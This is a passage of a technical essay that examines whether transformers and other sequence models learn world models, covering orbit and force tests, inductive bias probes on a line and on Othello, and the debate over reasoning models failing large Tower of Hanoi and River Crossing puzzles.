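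When the score counts the length of the force vector as well as its direction, even the ranking of the networks depends on the averaging method. Christou and colleagues divide the squared error by the squared true force, so a network that always predicts zero force scores 1, and lower is better. With all orbits pooled, the ordinary network scored 0.45 and the one with relative positions and TDV scored 0.66. When each orbit was scored separately and the scores were averaged, the results were 112 and 20. The pooled score mostly reflects orbits with strong forces, while the average mostly reflects orbits with weak forces, where a modest absolute error is many times the true value. The same problem could affect any test that fine-tunes on forces of very different sizes, including the original test.

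Lower forecast error did not reliably accompany better force learning. Pairwise geometry gave the lowest forecast error but one of the lowest scores for force direction. Networks that had predicted forces throughout pretraining made worse forecasts on average than ordinary ones, although their results varied widely between runs. The force scores in the table come from one pretraining run per network, but Christou and colleagues repeated part of the test with five. Training on angular momentum improved the forecasts in all five runs, but left the direction score unchanged at 0.29 and slightly worsened the pooled force error (0.46 instead of 0.38).

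A linear probe led to the same conclusion. Christou and colleagues used it to try to read the planet's acceleration from the internal activity of four of the networks, without fine-tuning them. The probe's errors were between 0.987 and 0.994, where always answering zero would score 1, even though the networks' forecast errors differed by a factor of three.

They also added another planet to a system, with no pull between the planets, so the correct forecast for the original planet stayed the same. The ordinary network's error for that planet rose from 5.5 to 197 AU². With relative positions, the error rose from 0.7 to 5.0, about as bad as assuming that the planet stands still. If a forecaster had used only the planet's own motion around its star, its forecast would not have changed. But these networks had never been trained on a system with two planets, and the extra tokens alone may have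 caused the larger errors.

### Is an ellipse a heuristic?

Vafa and colleagues write that their transformer recovered "piecemeal heuristics". Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), objects that transformers learn Kepler's laws, and that this is also a world model. He points out that people can predict the path of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and that several world models may do equally well on a single training task.

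Liu's evidence for ellipses comes from his group's networks, which took plain numbers as inputs and had a star of fixed mass, so it doesn't show that the original transformer fits ellipses. One way to test this would be to repeat the inductive bias probe with the ellipse's shape and orientation as the proposed state. A learner that relied only on the ellipse would treat all moments on the same orbit alike, even though the planet's position and the force on it change. None of the three studies made this comparison.

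"Heuristic" is a poor description of a network that encodes ellipses when the task is to predict where the planet will go next. Ink marks appear with skin cancer only in some photographs, but every planet in these simulations moves on an exact ellipse, and so would the planets in any new system simulated the same way. The word fits better when the conditions change. If the planets pulled on one another, their paths would no longer be exact ellipses, and a network that kept predicting ellipses would make errors that one using Newton's law would not. None of the studies included such planets, so none tested the networks where ellipses and Newton's law would give clearly different predictions.

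The claim that "transformers can't learn Newton's laws" rests on narrow evidence. Every orbit network that researchers fine-tuned on forces did poorly with few labels, however well it forecast orbits, but all of these networks received positions in bins. The networks in which force or the ellipse was almost perfectly readable took plain numbers as inputs, and nobody has yet reported how well they learn forces from a few labels. The poor results could therefore come from the way the networks learned to predict orbits, from the bins, or from both.

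## What do models of simple worlds and Othello use instead of the state?

The orbit networks forecast well but learned forces badly, and it is hard to tell what rule they followed. A network's rule is easier to identify in a world with few states, because a researcher can list them and check which ones the network confuses. Vafa and colleagues ran the inductive bias probe on lines of two to five positions and on Othello, with five types of network: the transformer, the LSTM, the RNN (the simplest recurrent network), and two newer designs, Mamba and Mamba-2. All but the transformer carry a memory from move to move.

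### The line

On the line of five positions, every pretrained network's top prediction was always legal, but the probe scores varied widely. The table also includes untrained networks of the same designs, which received only the probe's labels.

| Network | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
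| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

If R-IB is rescaled in the simplest way, the pretrained LSTM gave two histories that share a position the same label about 89% of the time, and the transformer did so 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two scores of a model that ignores the position add up to 1. The untrained networks were close to this, with totals between 1.01 and 1.17. Pretraining raised the LSTM's total to 1.70 but the transformer's only to 1.16. So all five networks learned something about position from predicting moves, but the transformer learned the least that was useful for new labels.

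Vafa and colleagues pretrained a new network for each line length. The scores were high on the shortest lines and fell as the number of positions grew. Peter Chang, one of the researchers, told MIT that the bias toward the true state was "pretty good" with two or three positions and then began to diverge.

Three positions may still have been easy because the legal moves identify the position completely. The walker can go right or stay at position 1, go either way or stay at position 2, and go left or stay at position 3. On a line of four, the two inner positions allow the same moves, and on a line of five, three positions do. A network that tracked only which moves are legal would get perfect scores on lines of two and three and start treating different positions as the same at four. A longer line is also harder to keep track of, so the decline alone doesn't show that this is what happened.

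### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing disks on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's disks between the new disk and another of the player's disks. The trapped disks then change colour. The networks learned from 20 million games, each written as a list of the squares played.

| Network | Legal top move, pretrained | R-IB, untrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, untrained | D-IB, pretrained |
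|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

(The text of the paper gives about 90% for the legal moves in one place, which doesn't match its own table.)

Vafa and colleagues write that all the networks did worse in Othello than on the line, and that the networks do not use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. The first claim is true of D-IB but not of R-IB, which was higher in Othello for four of the five pretrained networks. The second claim is harder to assess. Pretraining lowered D-IB for every type of network, so by this measure learning to play Othello made them worse at telling boards apart.

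### Grouping states by their legal moves

If the networks don't go by the board, they must go by something else. Vafa and colleagues propose that they group together states in which the same next moves are legal. Write Next(s) for the set of legal moves in state s. The *next-move partition* puts two histories x and x′ in the same group exactly when

Next(φ(x)) = Next(φ(x′)).

On the line of five, this gives three groups: position 1, positions 2 to 4, and position 5. In Othello, two different boards can also allow exactly the same moves.

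The hypothesis is plausible because the final layer of a network trained to predict the next move only has to produce the right probabilities, which are identical at positions 2, 3 and 4. Teoh and colleagues cite a theorem by Hu and colleagues that even perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee that a transformer's final hidden state summarises everything relevant to the future. A transformer can drop the distinction between positions 2 and 3 in its last layer and recompute it from the earlier moves at the next step. If it does, a new output layer added for fine-tuning would have little information for telling those positions apart.

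To test the hypothesis, Vafa and colleagues split D-IB in two. One part covers only pairs with different states but the same legal moves, and the other covers pairs whose legal moves differ too. An oracle would score 1 on both, but a learner that relied only on legal moves would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

| Pretrained network | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
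|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.521 | 0.798 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.519 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.625 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.485 | 0.729 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.694 |

Every network separated two states less often when they had the same legal moves than when they had different ones. Vafa and colleagues report that all of these gaps are statistically significant, and they conclude that the networks group together states with the same legal moves. Some gaps on the line are not much larger than the published standard errors, but both scores come from the same fine-tuned copies, so a paired comparison could be more precise than those errors suggest.

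But this is at most a tendency, since every score for "same moves" is far above 0. On the line, the LSTM separated positions 2, 3 and 4 nearly as well as an oracle would. The transformer's gap there was the second smallest, although the explanation based on its last layer suggests that transformers should have the largest gap, because a recurrent network needs its memory to carry the position forward.

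### How much of the merging does this explain?

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the next-move partition matters overall. D-IB is a weighted average of its two parts, so the three scores together show how common each kind of pair is. For the transformer on the line, the overall score is 0.677 and the parts are 0.626 and 0.710, which means about 39% of the pairs with different positions have the same legal moves. The other networks give the same percentage, as expected.

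If each network separated these pairs as well as it separated the rest, the transformer's D-IB would rise from 0.677 to 0.710 and Mamba's from 0.866 to 0.933, against a perfect score of 1. So on the line, merging positions with the same legal moves accounts for about a tenth of the transformer's shortfall and half of Mamba's.

The next-move partition explains almost none of the merging in Othello, because nearly all of it happened between boards with different legal moves, which a learner using that partition would have kept apart. The transformer's D-IB was 0.624 overall and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves. By the same calculation, fewer than 1% of the pairs with different boards had the same legal moves. Separating those pairs as well as the others would have raised the transformer's D-IB by only about 0.001.

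A looser version of the hypothesis, that the networks group boards whose legal moves largely overlap, could still be right. Othello positions often allow many moves, so two boards can share most but not all of their legal moves. If the networks merge such boards, the merging would show up in the "different moves" column. The published scores don't test the looser version, because the partition counts only exact matches.

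Even the small gaps could have other explanations. On the line, the positions with the same legal moves (2, 3 and 4) are also close together, at 1.3 steps apart on average compared with 2.3 for the other pairs. A network that tends to give neighbouring positions the same label would therefore produce the same kind of gap even if legal moves had no effect. Comparing only neighbouring positions could separate the two explanations. If legal moves matter, a network should merge positions 2 and 3 more often than positions 1 and 2.

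In Othello, the number of moves played causes a similar problem. If two boards from the probe's set of openings allow the same legal moves, they probably have the same number of disks, while most other pairs come from openings of different lengths. A network that relied partly on length would merge more of the pairs with the same legal moves.

### Wrong boards with the right moves

Vafa and colleagues also looked for the partition more directly. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on a million games to output the whole board, then measured how often the predicted board was exactly right and how often it allowed the same legal moves as the true one. In one published example, the predicted board has several wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves. The Mamba networks in particular had trouble reproducing complete boards, but the boards they produced often had the right legal moves. Vafa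 and colleagues describe this as recovering "enough of" the board to work out the legal next moves.

The result is suggestive, but some of it follows from how the two measures work. A board that is exactly right always has the right legal moves, so the second measure can never be lower than the first. The first is also very strict, since a network that gets each of the 64 squares right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect board only 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of the time. Many errors also leave the legal moves unchanged, because a disk's colour affects them only if the disk lies on a line along which a player could trap disks.

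The published experiment did not compare the network's mistakes with random ones. One could take the true boards, randomly change as many squares as the network got wrong, and count how often the legal moves stay the same. If the network's boards kept the right moves much more often than the randomly changed ones, that would be good evidence that pretraining had favoured the squares that matter for the next move.

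### Do the scores predict success on new tasks?

A low probe score would matter more if it meant that a network would struggle with real tasks. Vafa and colleagues tested this with three questions about the board, each asked after every move of a game:

- *Majority:* are there more black disks or more white disks?
- *Board balance:* does black have more disks in the top half or the bottom half?
- *Edge balance:* is black ahead on the squares along the edge?

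The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Network | Majority, untrained | Majority, pretrained | Board balance, untrained | Board balance, pretrained | Edge balance, untrained | Edge balance, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 75.5 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 85.6 | 81.6 | 96.4 |
| LSTM | 78.6 | 90.1 | 86.4 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
| Transformer | 75.4 | 95.6 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
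| Mamba | 81.6 | 93.7 | 88.8 | 93.1 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 82.1 | 97.0 | 89.1 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 99.5 |

Pretraining helped in all 15 comparisons. The edge task left little room for improvement, perhaps because the edge is empty at the start of every game, so the early answers are always the same.

Vafa and colleagues then correlated these results with a ratio of the two probe scores. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97, including those for a finer measure that takes the networks' confidence into account. They conclude that networks with a better inductive bias do better on new tasks. But they published the correlations without signs, and they define the ratio in two ways, as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) in the main text and as R-IB / D-IB in the caption of the results table.

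Recomputing the correlations with accuracy from the published tables shows that the published correlations used the first definition of the ratio. With all ten networks included (five types, each with and without pretraining), that definition reproduces the published magnitudes to within rounding, but the recomputed correlations are negative.

| Task | Published, without sign | R-IB / (1 − D-IB), all ten | Same ratio, without the untrained RNN | Same ratio, pretrained only | R-IB / D-IB, all ten |
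|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.48 | −0.48 | −0.55 | −0.62 | 0.70 |
| Board balance | 0.65 | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.67 | 0.73 |
| Edge balance | 0.96 | −0.96 | −0.43 | −0.60 | 0.78 |

So under the main text's definition, networks with a higher ratio did worse on the new tasks, the opposite of the stated conclusion.

The 0.96 depends mostly on one network, the untrained RNN. It gave nearly random labels, so its D-IB was 0.990 and its ratio was 0.228/0.010, or about 23. No other network had a ratio above 4.6. The RNN's ratio is also very unstable, since a D-IB of 0.985 would have reduced it to about 15. Without this network, the correlation for edge balance shrinks to −0.43. The correlations for the five pretrained networks alone are also negative, but five points are far too few to establish a trend.

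The caption's definition gives positive correlations, but it is a strange measure of whether a network uses the state. The ratio rises as D-IB falls, so a network can score higher by merging states. The pretrained transformer scores 0.703/0.624 ≈ 1.13, while an oracle given the true board would score only 1. In Othello, pretraining mostly raised R-IB, always lowered D-IB and always improved accuracy on the new tasks, so a ratio that rises with pretraining will correlate with accuracy whatever the reason for the improvement.

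### When an untrained transformer scores higher

The two Othello transformers show the problem most clearly. Their R-IB was nearly the same, at 0.708 without pretraining and 0.703 with it. The transformer without pretraining had a much higher D-IB (0.843 compared with 0.624), a difference more than five times its standard error. Its R-IB and D-IB added up to 1.55, the highest total of all ten networks.

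The untrained transformer was the worst of the ten on the majority task, with 75.4% correct, even though one would expect from the scores above that it would be the best at learning new facts about the board. The pretrained transformer got 95.6%, so pretraining removed about four fifths of the errors.

The untrained transformer had never seen a game of Othello before the probe, so its high scores can't come from a world model learned by predicting moves. They more likely come from counting, since a learner that used only the number of moves played would score close to perfect on the Othello probe. Transformers normally receive each move's place in the sequence as part of the input, so even an untrained one could easily keep track of the count. The number of moves barely helps predict which colour is ahead, and this would explain the poor result on the majority task.

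Counting explains why the untrained transformer scored so high, but it may not explain why pretraining lowered D-IB for all five types of network. The probe's coin-flip labels may have caused the drop, because they penalise a network that gives similar boards similar labels. This tendency would help in the majority task, where two boards that differ in one or two squares usually have the same answer. If pretraining taught the networks what is on most squares, and they gave similar boards similar labels, they would learn the majority task faster but also merge more boards in the probe. The published figures show this pattern, but nobody has tested either explanation.

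Other measures have also been unreliable on untrained networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examined a score for how well automatically written descriptions fit the features found inside a language model. Trained models and models with randomised weights got similar scores.

It is therefore risky to conclude from a low Othello score that a network lacks a world model. On the line, pretraining raised R-IB for every network and D-IB for all but the transformer, so the scores there at least respond to what the networks learned about position. In Othello, the same comparison would suggest that pretraining damaged the transformer's knowledge of the board, even though the pretrained transformer was far better at answering questions about the board. Studies of the internals of such networks, including *Revisiting the Othello World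 Model Hypothesis* (2025), have also recovered the board layout from them.

The results on the new tasks don't prove that the pretrained transformer uses the full board either. A network can predict which colour is ahead from a good estimate of the two totals, even if it gets some squares wrong. A score of 95.6% could come from a complete board, a board with a few errors, or a running count that never represents individual squares.

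## When can a model fail and still have the mechanism?

In Othello, an untrained transformer outscored a trained one, so a low probe score there did not necessarily mean that a model lacked the state. Extrapolation tests can also mislead for more ordinary reasons. The input may omit information the right answer depends on, fine-tuning may disturb what the model had learned, the model may misapply a correct rule, and sometimes the question itself is faulty. A tester can check for each of these problems, but the published studies checked for only some.

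### When the input leaves out part of the state

The argument from splitting errors assumes that the input determines the state. The walker's moves do determine the position, but one can learn almost nothing about a planet's mass from its path. Let M be the star's mass, m the planet's mass and r the distance between them. The star pulls on the planet with the force GMm/r², which accelerates the planet by GM/r². The planet pulls back equally hard, which accelerates the star by Gm/r² in the opposite direction. Relative to the star, the planet therefore accelerates by

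G(M + m)/r².

A planet's path around its star depends only on the sum of their masses, while the force between them depends on the product. To find each mass separately, one must also track the star, which circles the common centre of mass at a distance of about am/M, where a is the orbit's semimajor axis, m is the planet's mass and M is the star's.

Vafa and colleagues drew the planets' masses from between one ten-millionth and one thousandth of the Sun's mass, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A planet near the middle of the ranges might have 0.00001 solar masses and orbit 21 AU from a star of 2.75 solar masses. The star would move in a circle with a radius of 0.00008 AU, about half a percent of the width of a bin. If the planet were ten times heavier and the star lighter by the mass the planet gained, the recorded positions would hardly change, but the force would be ten times stronger.

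Without any labels for such a system, even a model that knows Newton's law has to guess the planet's mass. The guess that minimises its squared error is the average mass. The share of the variation in force strength that it can then explain is at most

(average of m)² / (average of m²) ≈ 2/ln(10,000) ≈ 0.22,

where 10,000 is the ratio of the heaviest planet to the lightest.

Vafa and colleagues took precautions against part of this problem. In the test on the Sun's eight planets, they divided all the force vectors in an orbit by the length of the longest one, which cancels both masses. For a nearly circular orbit like the Earth's, the correct vectors then have almost constant length and point at the Sun. The transformer still did poorly, and a lack of information about the masses cannot explain that result.

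In the larger test of force strength, they left the forces unnormalised so that the answers would still depend on the star's mass. As a precaution, they labelled two moments from each test system. In principle one label is enough, because Fr² stays constant along an orbit. But the transformer received these labels during fine-tuning, mixed with labels from 9,000 other systems, rather than as part of its input. It therefore had to store a separate constant in its weights for each of 1,000 paths. A network could have learned the inverse-square law and still be bad at storing these constants. The oracle's success doesn't rule this out, because the oracle received the true state, including both masses. A fairer comparison would give an oracle only the recorded positions and the same labels.

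However, a network that had learned the law but always used an average value for the missing planet mass would produce forces proportional to M/r². Symbolic regression should then have returned that formula, but none of the five formulas it returned falls off with the square of the distance.

The masses can be recovered in the rerun with two bodies of comparable mass. The bodies' distances from their common centre of mass satisfy M₁r₁ = M₂r₂, so their positions give the ratio of the masses, and their relative motion gives the sum. Some sequences may still contain little of this information, because the researchers kept the original range of orbit sizes although the two masses together now averaged only about 1% of the Sun's mass. At that mass, a pair 21 AU apart takes about 960 years to complete one orbit, and 1,000 weekly observations would cover 2% of it, though the sequences with six-month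 steps cover far more. The transformer failed here too, giving a force that fell off exponentially.

The problem probably affects the inductive bias probe less than it affects the force test. The probe's labels are weighted sums of the six numbers in the state. If the researchers entered masses in solar masses and positions in AU, a planet's mass contributed almost nothing to any label.

### When fine-tuning does not reach what the model knows

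Fine-tuning may fail to connect the new answers to something the network already computes, or it may overwrite it.

The best-known evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability comes from language models. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), fine-tuning taught a small version of GPT-3 to name fictional people from their descriptions with 99.9% accuracy, but the model scored 0% when asked for the descriptions from the names. When the statements linking the names and descriptions were in the prompt instead, GPT-3 models of four sizes reversed between 97% and 100% of them.

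Lampinen and colleagues found the same gap in Gemini 1.5 Flash. Whatever the question, the fine-tuned model always preferred names it had seen as answers during fine-tuning, so the near-zero score reflected a bias that the test itself had introduced. They largely removed the gap by having a model write out reversals and other inferences with the training sentences in its prompt, then adding these to the fine-tuning data.

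In experiments from the 1920s onwards, rats that had explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty later ran straight to the food or water when they needed it. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks, by contrast, mostly learn information in the form that the current task requires. A network trained on information for one task may fail to use it for a second, even if it can do the second task when the same information is in its input. Putting the original experience back into the input often lets it do the second task. The force on a planet is latent information in this sense, since the network never needed to output it during pretraining.

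Prompting does not always generalize better than fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages with exact grammars, using the same example strings for fine-tuning and prompting. They measured whether a model assigned higher probability to grammatical strings than to slightly corrupted ones. Fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same language, and the two methods tied on strings from other languages. Both methods produced similar preferences among strings when the models had learned a language only partly, but these preferences diverged as the models learned it better. Lampinen and colleagues also report exceptions. Plain fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversed facts that belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, and prompting barely helped with categories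 about which the data gave only one fact.

These results don't apply directly to orbits. The language models got the new facts during fine-tuning, whereas the orbit transformer would have had to learn Newton's law in pretraining. It also reads only positions, so nobody can put a few labelled forces in its prompt and compare the results. The experiments show that how a model is taught can determine whether it passes, but they don't show that this explains the orbit transformer's failure.

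To check for overwriting, a tester could put the original output layer back on the fine-tuned network and see whether it still predicts orbits. To check whether the fine-tuning method works at all, the tester could use the same number of labels to teach the network something simpler, such as the planet's distance from the star. If the network fails at that too, its failure on forces is not specifically about Newton's law. Such a failure is quite possible, given the distorted map of space that Liu and colleagues found. Repeating the runs would also help, because identical set-ups can produce substantially different results, as Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) point out in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*.

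Vafa and colleagues have two good replies. First, for the force vectors, they tried learning rates across a 500-fold range and kept the version with the lowest held-out error, so the failure did not come from one careless setting. Second, they define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that takes a dataset and returns a predictor, which makes fine-tuning part of what they are testing. A physicist who wants forces from a handful of labels gets bad ones whether the problem is in the pretrained network or the fine-tuning. But the second reply limits the conclusion to how the network learns, and leaves open what it had computed before fine-tuning.

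### When the model carries out a correct rule badly

Suppose a model tracks the walker's position by the right rule but makes an error on 1% of moves and never recovers. It processes two histories of 100 moves without an error only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time. If the labels are coin flips, it will give different labels to about 43% of the pairs that share a position, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model with the right mechanism can look almost like one that ignores the position.

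Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured such slips with a task much like the walker's. Each language model had a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. There was nothing to plan and nothing to remember from training. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it can complete

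H = ln s / ln p

steps with a success rate of s. For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 steps at p = 0.999.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of the group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes later on, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not. In a separate test with all the words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could manage 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit of 120 probably doesn't mean that it lacked a method for adding longer lists.

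A model can also fail because it has too little memory. State-space models, such as Mamba, have a memory of fixed size. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave these models an external memory, and those trained on small logical graphs could then solve graphs with 1,000 nodes. Extrapolation was much weaker on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the length of the answer grows exponentially with the number of disks.

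When orbital positions are rounded, a correct rule can give wrong answers. Suppose a planet 30 AU from a star like the Sun is observed every week. Between two observations, gravity bends its path by about 0.000016 AU, a thousandth of the width of the bins to which positions are rounded. The bending takes about 42 weeks to add up to one bin. Newton's laws allow the star's pull to be calculated from three successive exact positions, but a network that used this method on rounded positions would get nonsense.

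To check whether the encoding caused a failure, testers can run an exact calculation on the same rounded positions that the network receives. If the calculation also fails, the encoding is to blame. To check whether errors built up over the input, they can vary its length, or give the model the correct state halfway through and see whether its errors start again from a low level. However, the orbit transformer made very accurate forecasts from the same rounded positions, so anyone who blames the encoding for the wrong forces has to explain why it did not also spoil the orbit forecasts.

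### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

All of these difficulties arose in a public argument about reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that such models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles grow, so a model with the right procedure should be able to extend it to larger ones.

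In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacks of blocks. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers took 25 samples for each model and puzzle size, with limits of up to 64,000 tokens for Claude and DeepSeek. A simulator checked every move.

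Accuracy fell to near zero beyond a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. Near that size, the models also began to write less, even though most were well below their output limits. Giving them a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi before its first error, but only about four in River Crossing.

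Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, argued that the test was flawed. The original study had scored models as failing on River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution. Lawsen also argued that models deliberately cut long answers short, citing an output that read "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked for a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, several models did very well, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

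The objection that some puzzles were impossible was correct, and running a solver on every puzzle beforehand would have caught the mistake. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

The objection about length is weaker. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, so a limit of 64,000 first prevents a full answer at 13 disks. An early draft of Lawsen's reply put the limit at six or seven disks, on the assumption that models must repeat the growing list of moves at every step. He corrected this and acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit. Shojaee and colleagues added that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.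 Stopping early would not explain these errors, because it only leaves the list of moves incomplete.

A constant rate of small random slips does not explain the collapse. If Claude slipped about once in 40 moves, it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 0.975³¹ ≈ 46% of the time, but its accuracy there was nearly perfect. So the rate must have risen with the number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which makes a model always pick its most probable next token, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out bad luck in sampling, but not mistakes in the model's most probable answer.

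"The Illusion of Thinking" reports that models did no better when given the algorithm, and treats this as a sign of a deeper limit, because following a procedure should be easier than finding one. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models may already have known the procedure and failed to carry it out, in which case supplying it would not help.

A later rerun, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), used at most eight disks so that token limits could not cause a failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the current arrangement of disks. The model still failed consistently from around eight disks, and they concluded that the length of the output was not the main difficulty. This rules out the token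 limit as an explanation, but errors could still accumulate, since a model that gets 99% of moves right would complete all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time.

On solvable versions of River Crossing, the same model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because it can be solved by repeating a simple cycle in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, for a total of 197 crossings. So the size of a puzzle is a poor measure of how much a model has to work out.

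Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had GPT-4.1 mini solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Each call to the model produced one move. The prompt contained a strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement. For each move the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead, and it discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right one with probability

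1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³).

At p = 0.999, the chance of a wrong decision anywhere in the puzzle is about 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of finishing would be practically zero.

In their preliminary tests of several models, the error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, whereas it rose in the Apple study. This difference suggests that the models had more trouble keeping track of the disks over a long answer than with the rule for the next move. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models and only one supplied the previous move.

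An accuracy of zero doesn't show why a model failed, so it helps to record how each attempt fails. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) did this for small models trained on similar puzzles. In block stacking, GPT-2 was stuck in a loop in 81% of its failures on puzzles like those in its training data. On puzzles unlike its training data, 91% of its failures were illegal moves. Only the illegal moves suggest that the model had lost track of the blocks or the rules.

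### When the state is finer than the task needs

A model can also fail because the tester tests for a state that includes distinctions the original task never required. The planet's mass, for example, has almost no effect on its path, so it is useless for predicting the path and almost impossible to recover from it. A tester could avoid needing the mass by asking for the planet's acceleration instead of the force. Christou and colleagues used linear probes to look for acceleration and barely found it, although their networks also received positions in bins.

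A complete Othello board can include details that don't affect which later moves are legal. A move affects only disks on the lines through the newly filled square, so once the row, column and both diagonals through a disk are full, no later move can flip that disk or use it to trap others. Two boards that differ only in that disk's colour therefore allow the same continuations. By the Myhill–Nerode criterion they are the same state, and training on legal moves does not reward a network for distinguishing them.

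This excuse does not apply to the Othello probe. Its inputs were openings of at most ten moves, so the board held at most 14 disks. A row and a column together have 15 squares, so no disk could have been closed off in this way. The networks may still have ignored differences that do not affect the next move but could matter later.

The general control is to work out the coarsest state that the training task requires and score the model against that as well as the fine state. A model that passes with the coarse state and fails with the fine one has learned what its training required. It may still be unsuitable for a purpose that needs the fine state. For example, working out who is winning at Othello requires the colour of every disk, including those that no longer affect play. But failure to track those disks is weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the rules of the game.

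### Competence and performance

Linguists describe this situation with two terms that go back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. *Competence* is what a speaker knows about a language, and *performance* is what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. People who know English well can lose track of a long sentence, but we don't take this as evidence that they don't know English grammar. Sinha and colleagues similarly separate planning from execution.

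A defender of any model can use this distinction to excuse any failure, by saying that the model has the mechanism but something else prevented it from using it. Each excuse moves the likelihood ratio closer to 1, and with enough of them no failure would count as evidence.

An explanation that excuses a model's failure should predict something that the rival hypothesis does not. The model that slips on 1% of the walker's moves should split about 9% of pairs when the histories are 10 moves long and about 43% when they are 100 moves long. A learner that uses only the last move should split roughly 14% of pairs at either length. If the splitting rate is the same for short and long histories, slips do not explain the failure.

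Several proposed excuses for model failures have been tested in this way, with mixed results. Impossible puzzles explained some of the failures in River Crossing, but not those with three pairs. Token limits do not explain early wrong moves in the Tower of Hanoi, and missing masses do not explain incorrect arrows after normalisation. It is still unclear whether fine-tuning hid or damaged something in the orbit transformer, because nobody has reported the controls needed to find out.

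Removing an obstacle also requires care, because the help can include the mechanism being tested. GPT-4.1 mini received both a strategy and the current arrangement of disks, so its million correct moves show that it could carry out single steps reliably, but not that it would have found the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues note that language models often suggest this strategy without being given one, which is separate evidence. For the orbit network, it would be fair to supply the masses and the distance and test whether it combines them correctly. Supplying the acceleration as well would leave it with only a multiplication to do.

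## When can a model pass without having the mechanism?

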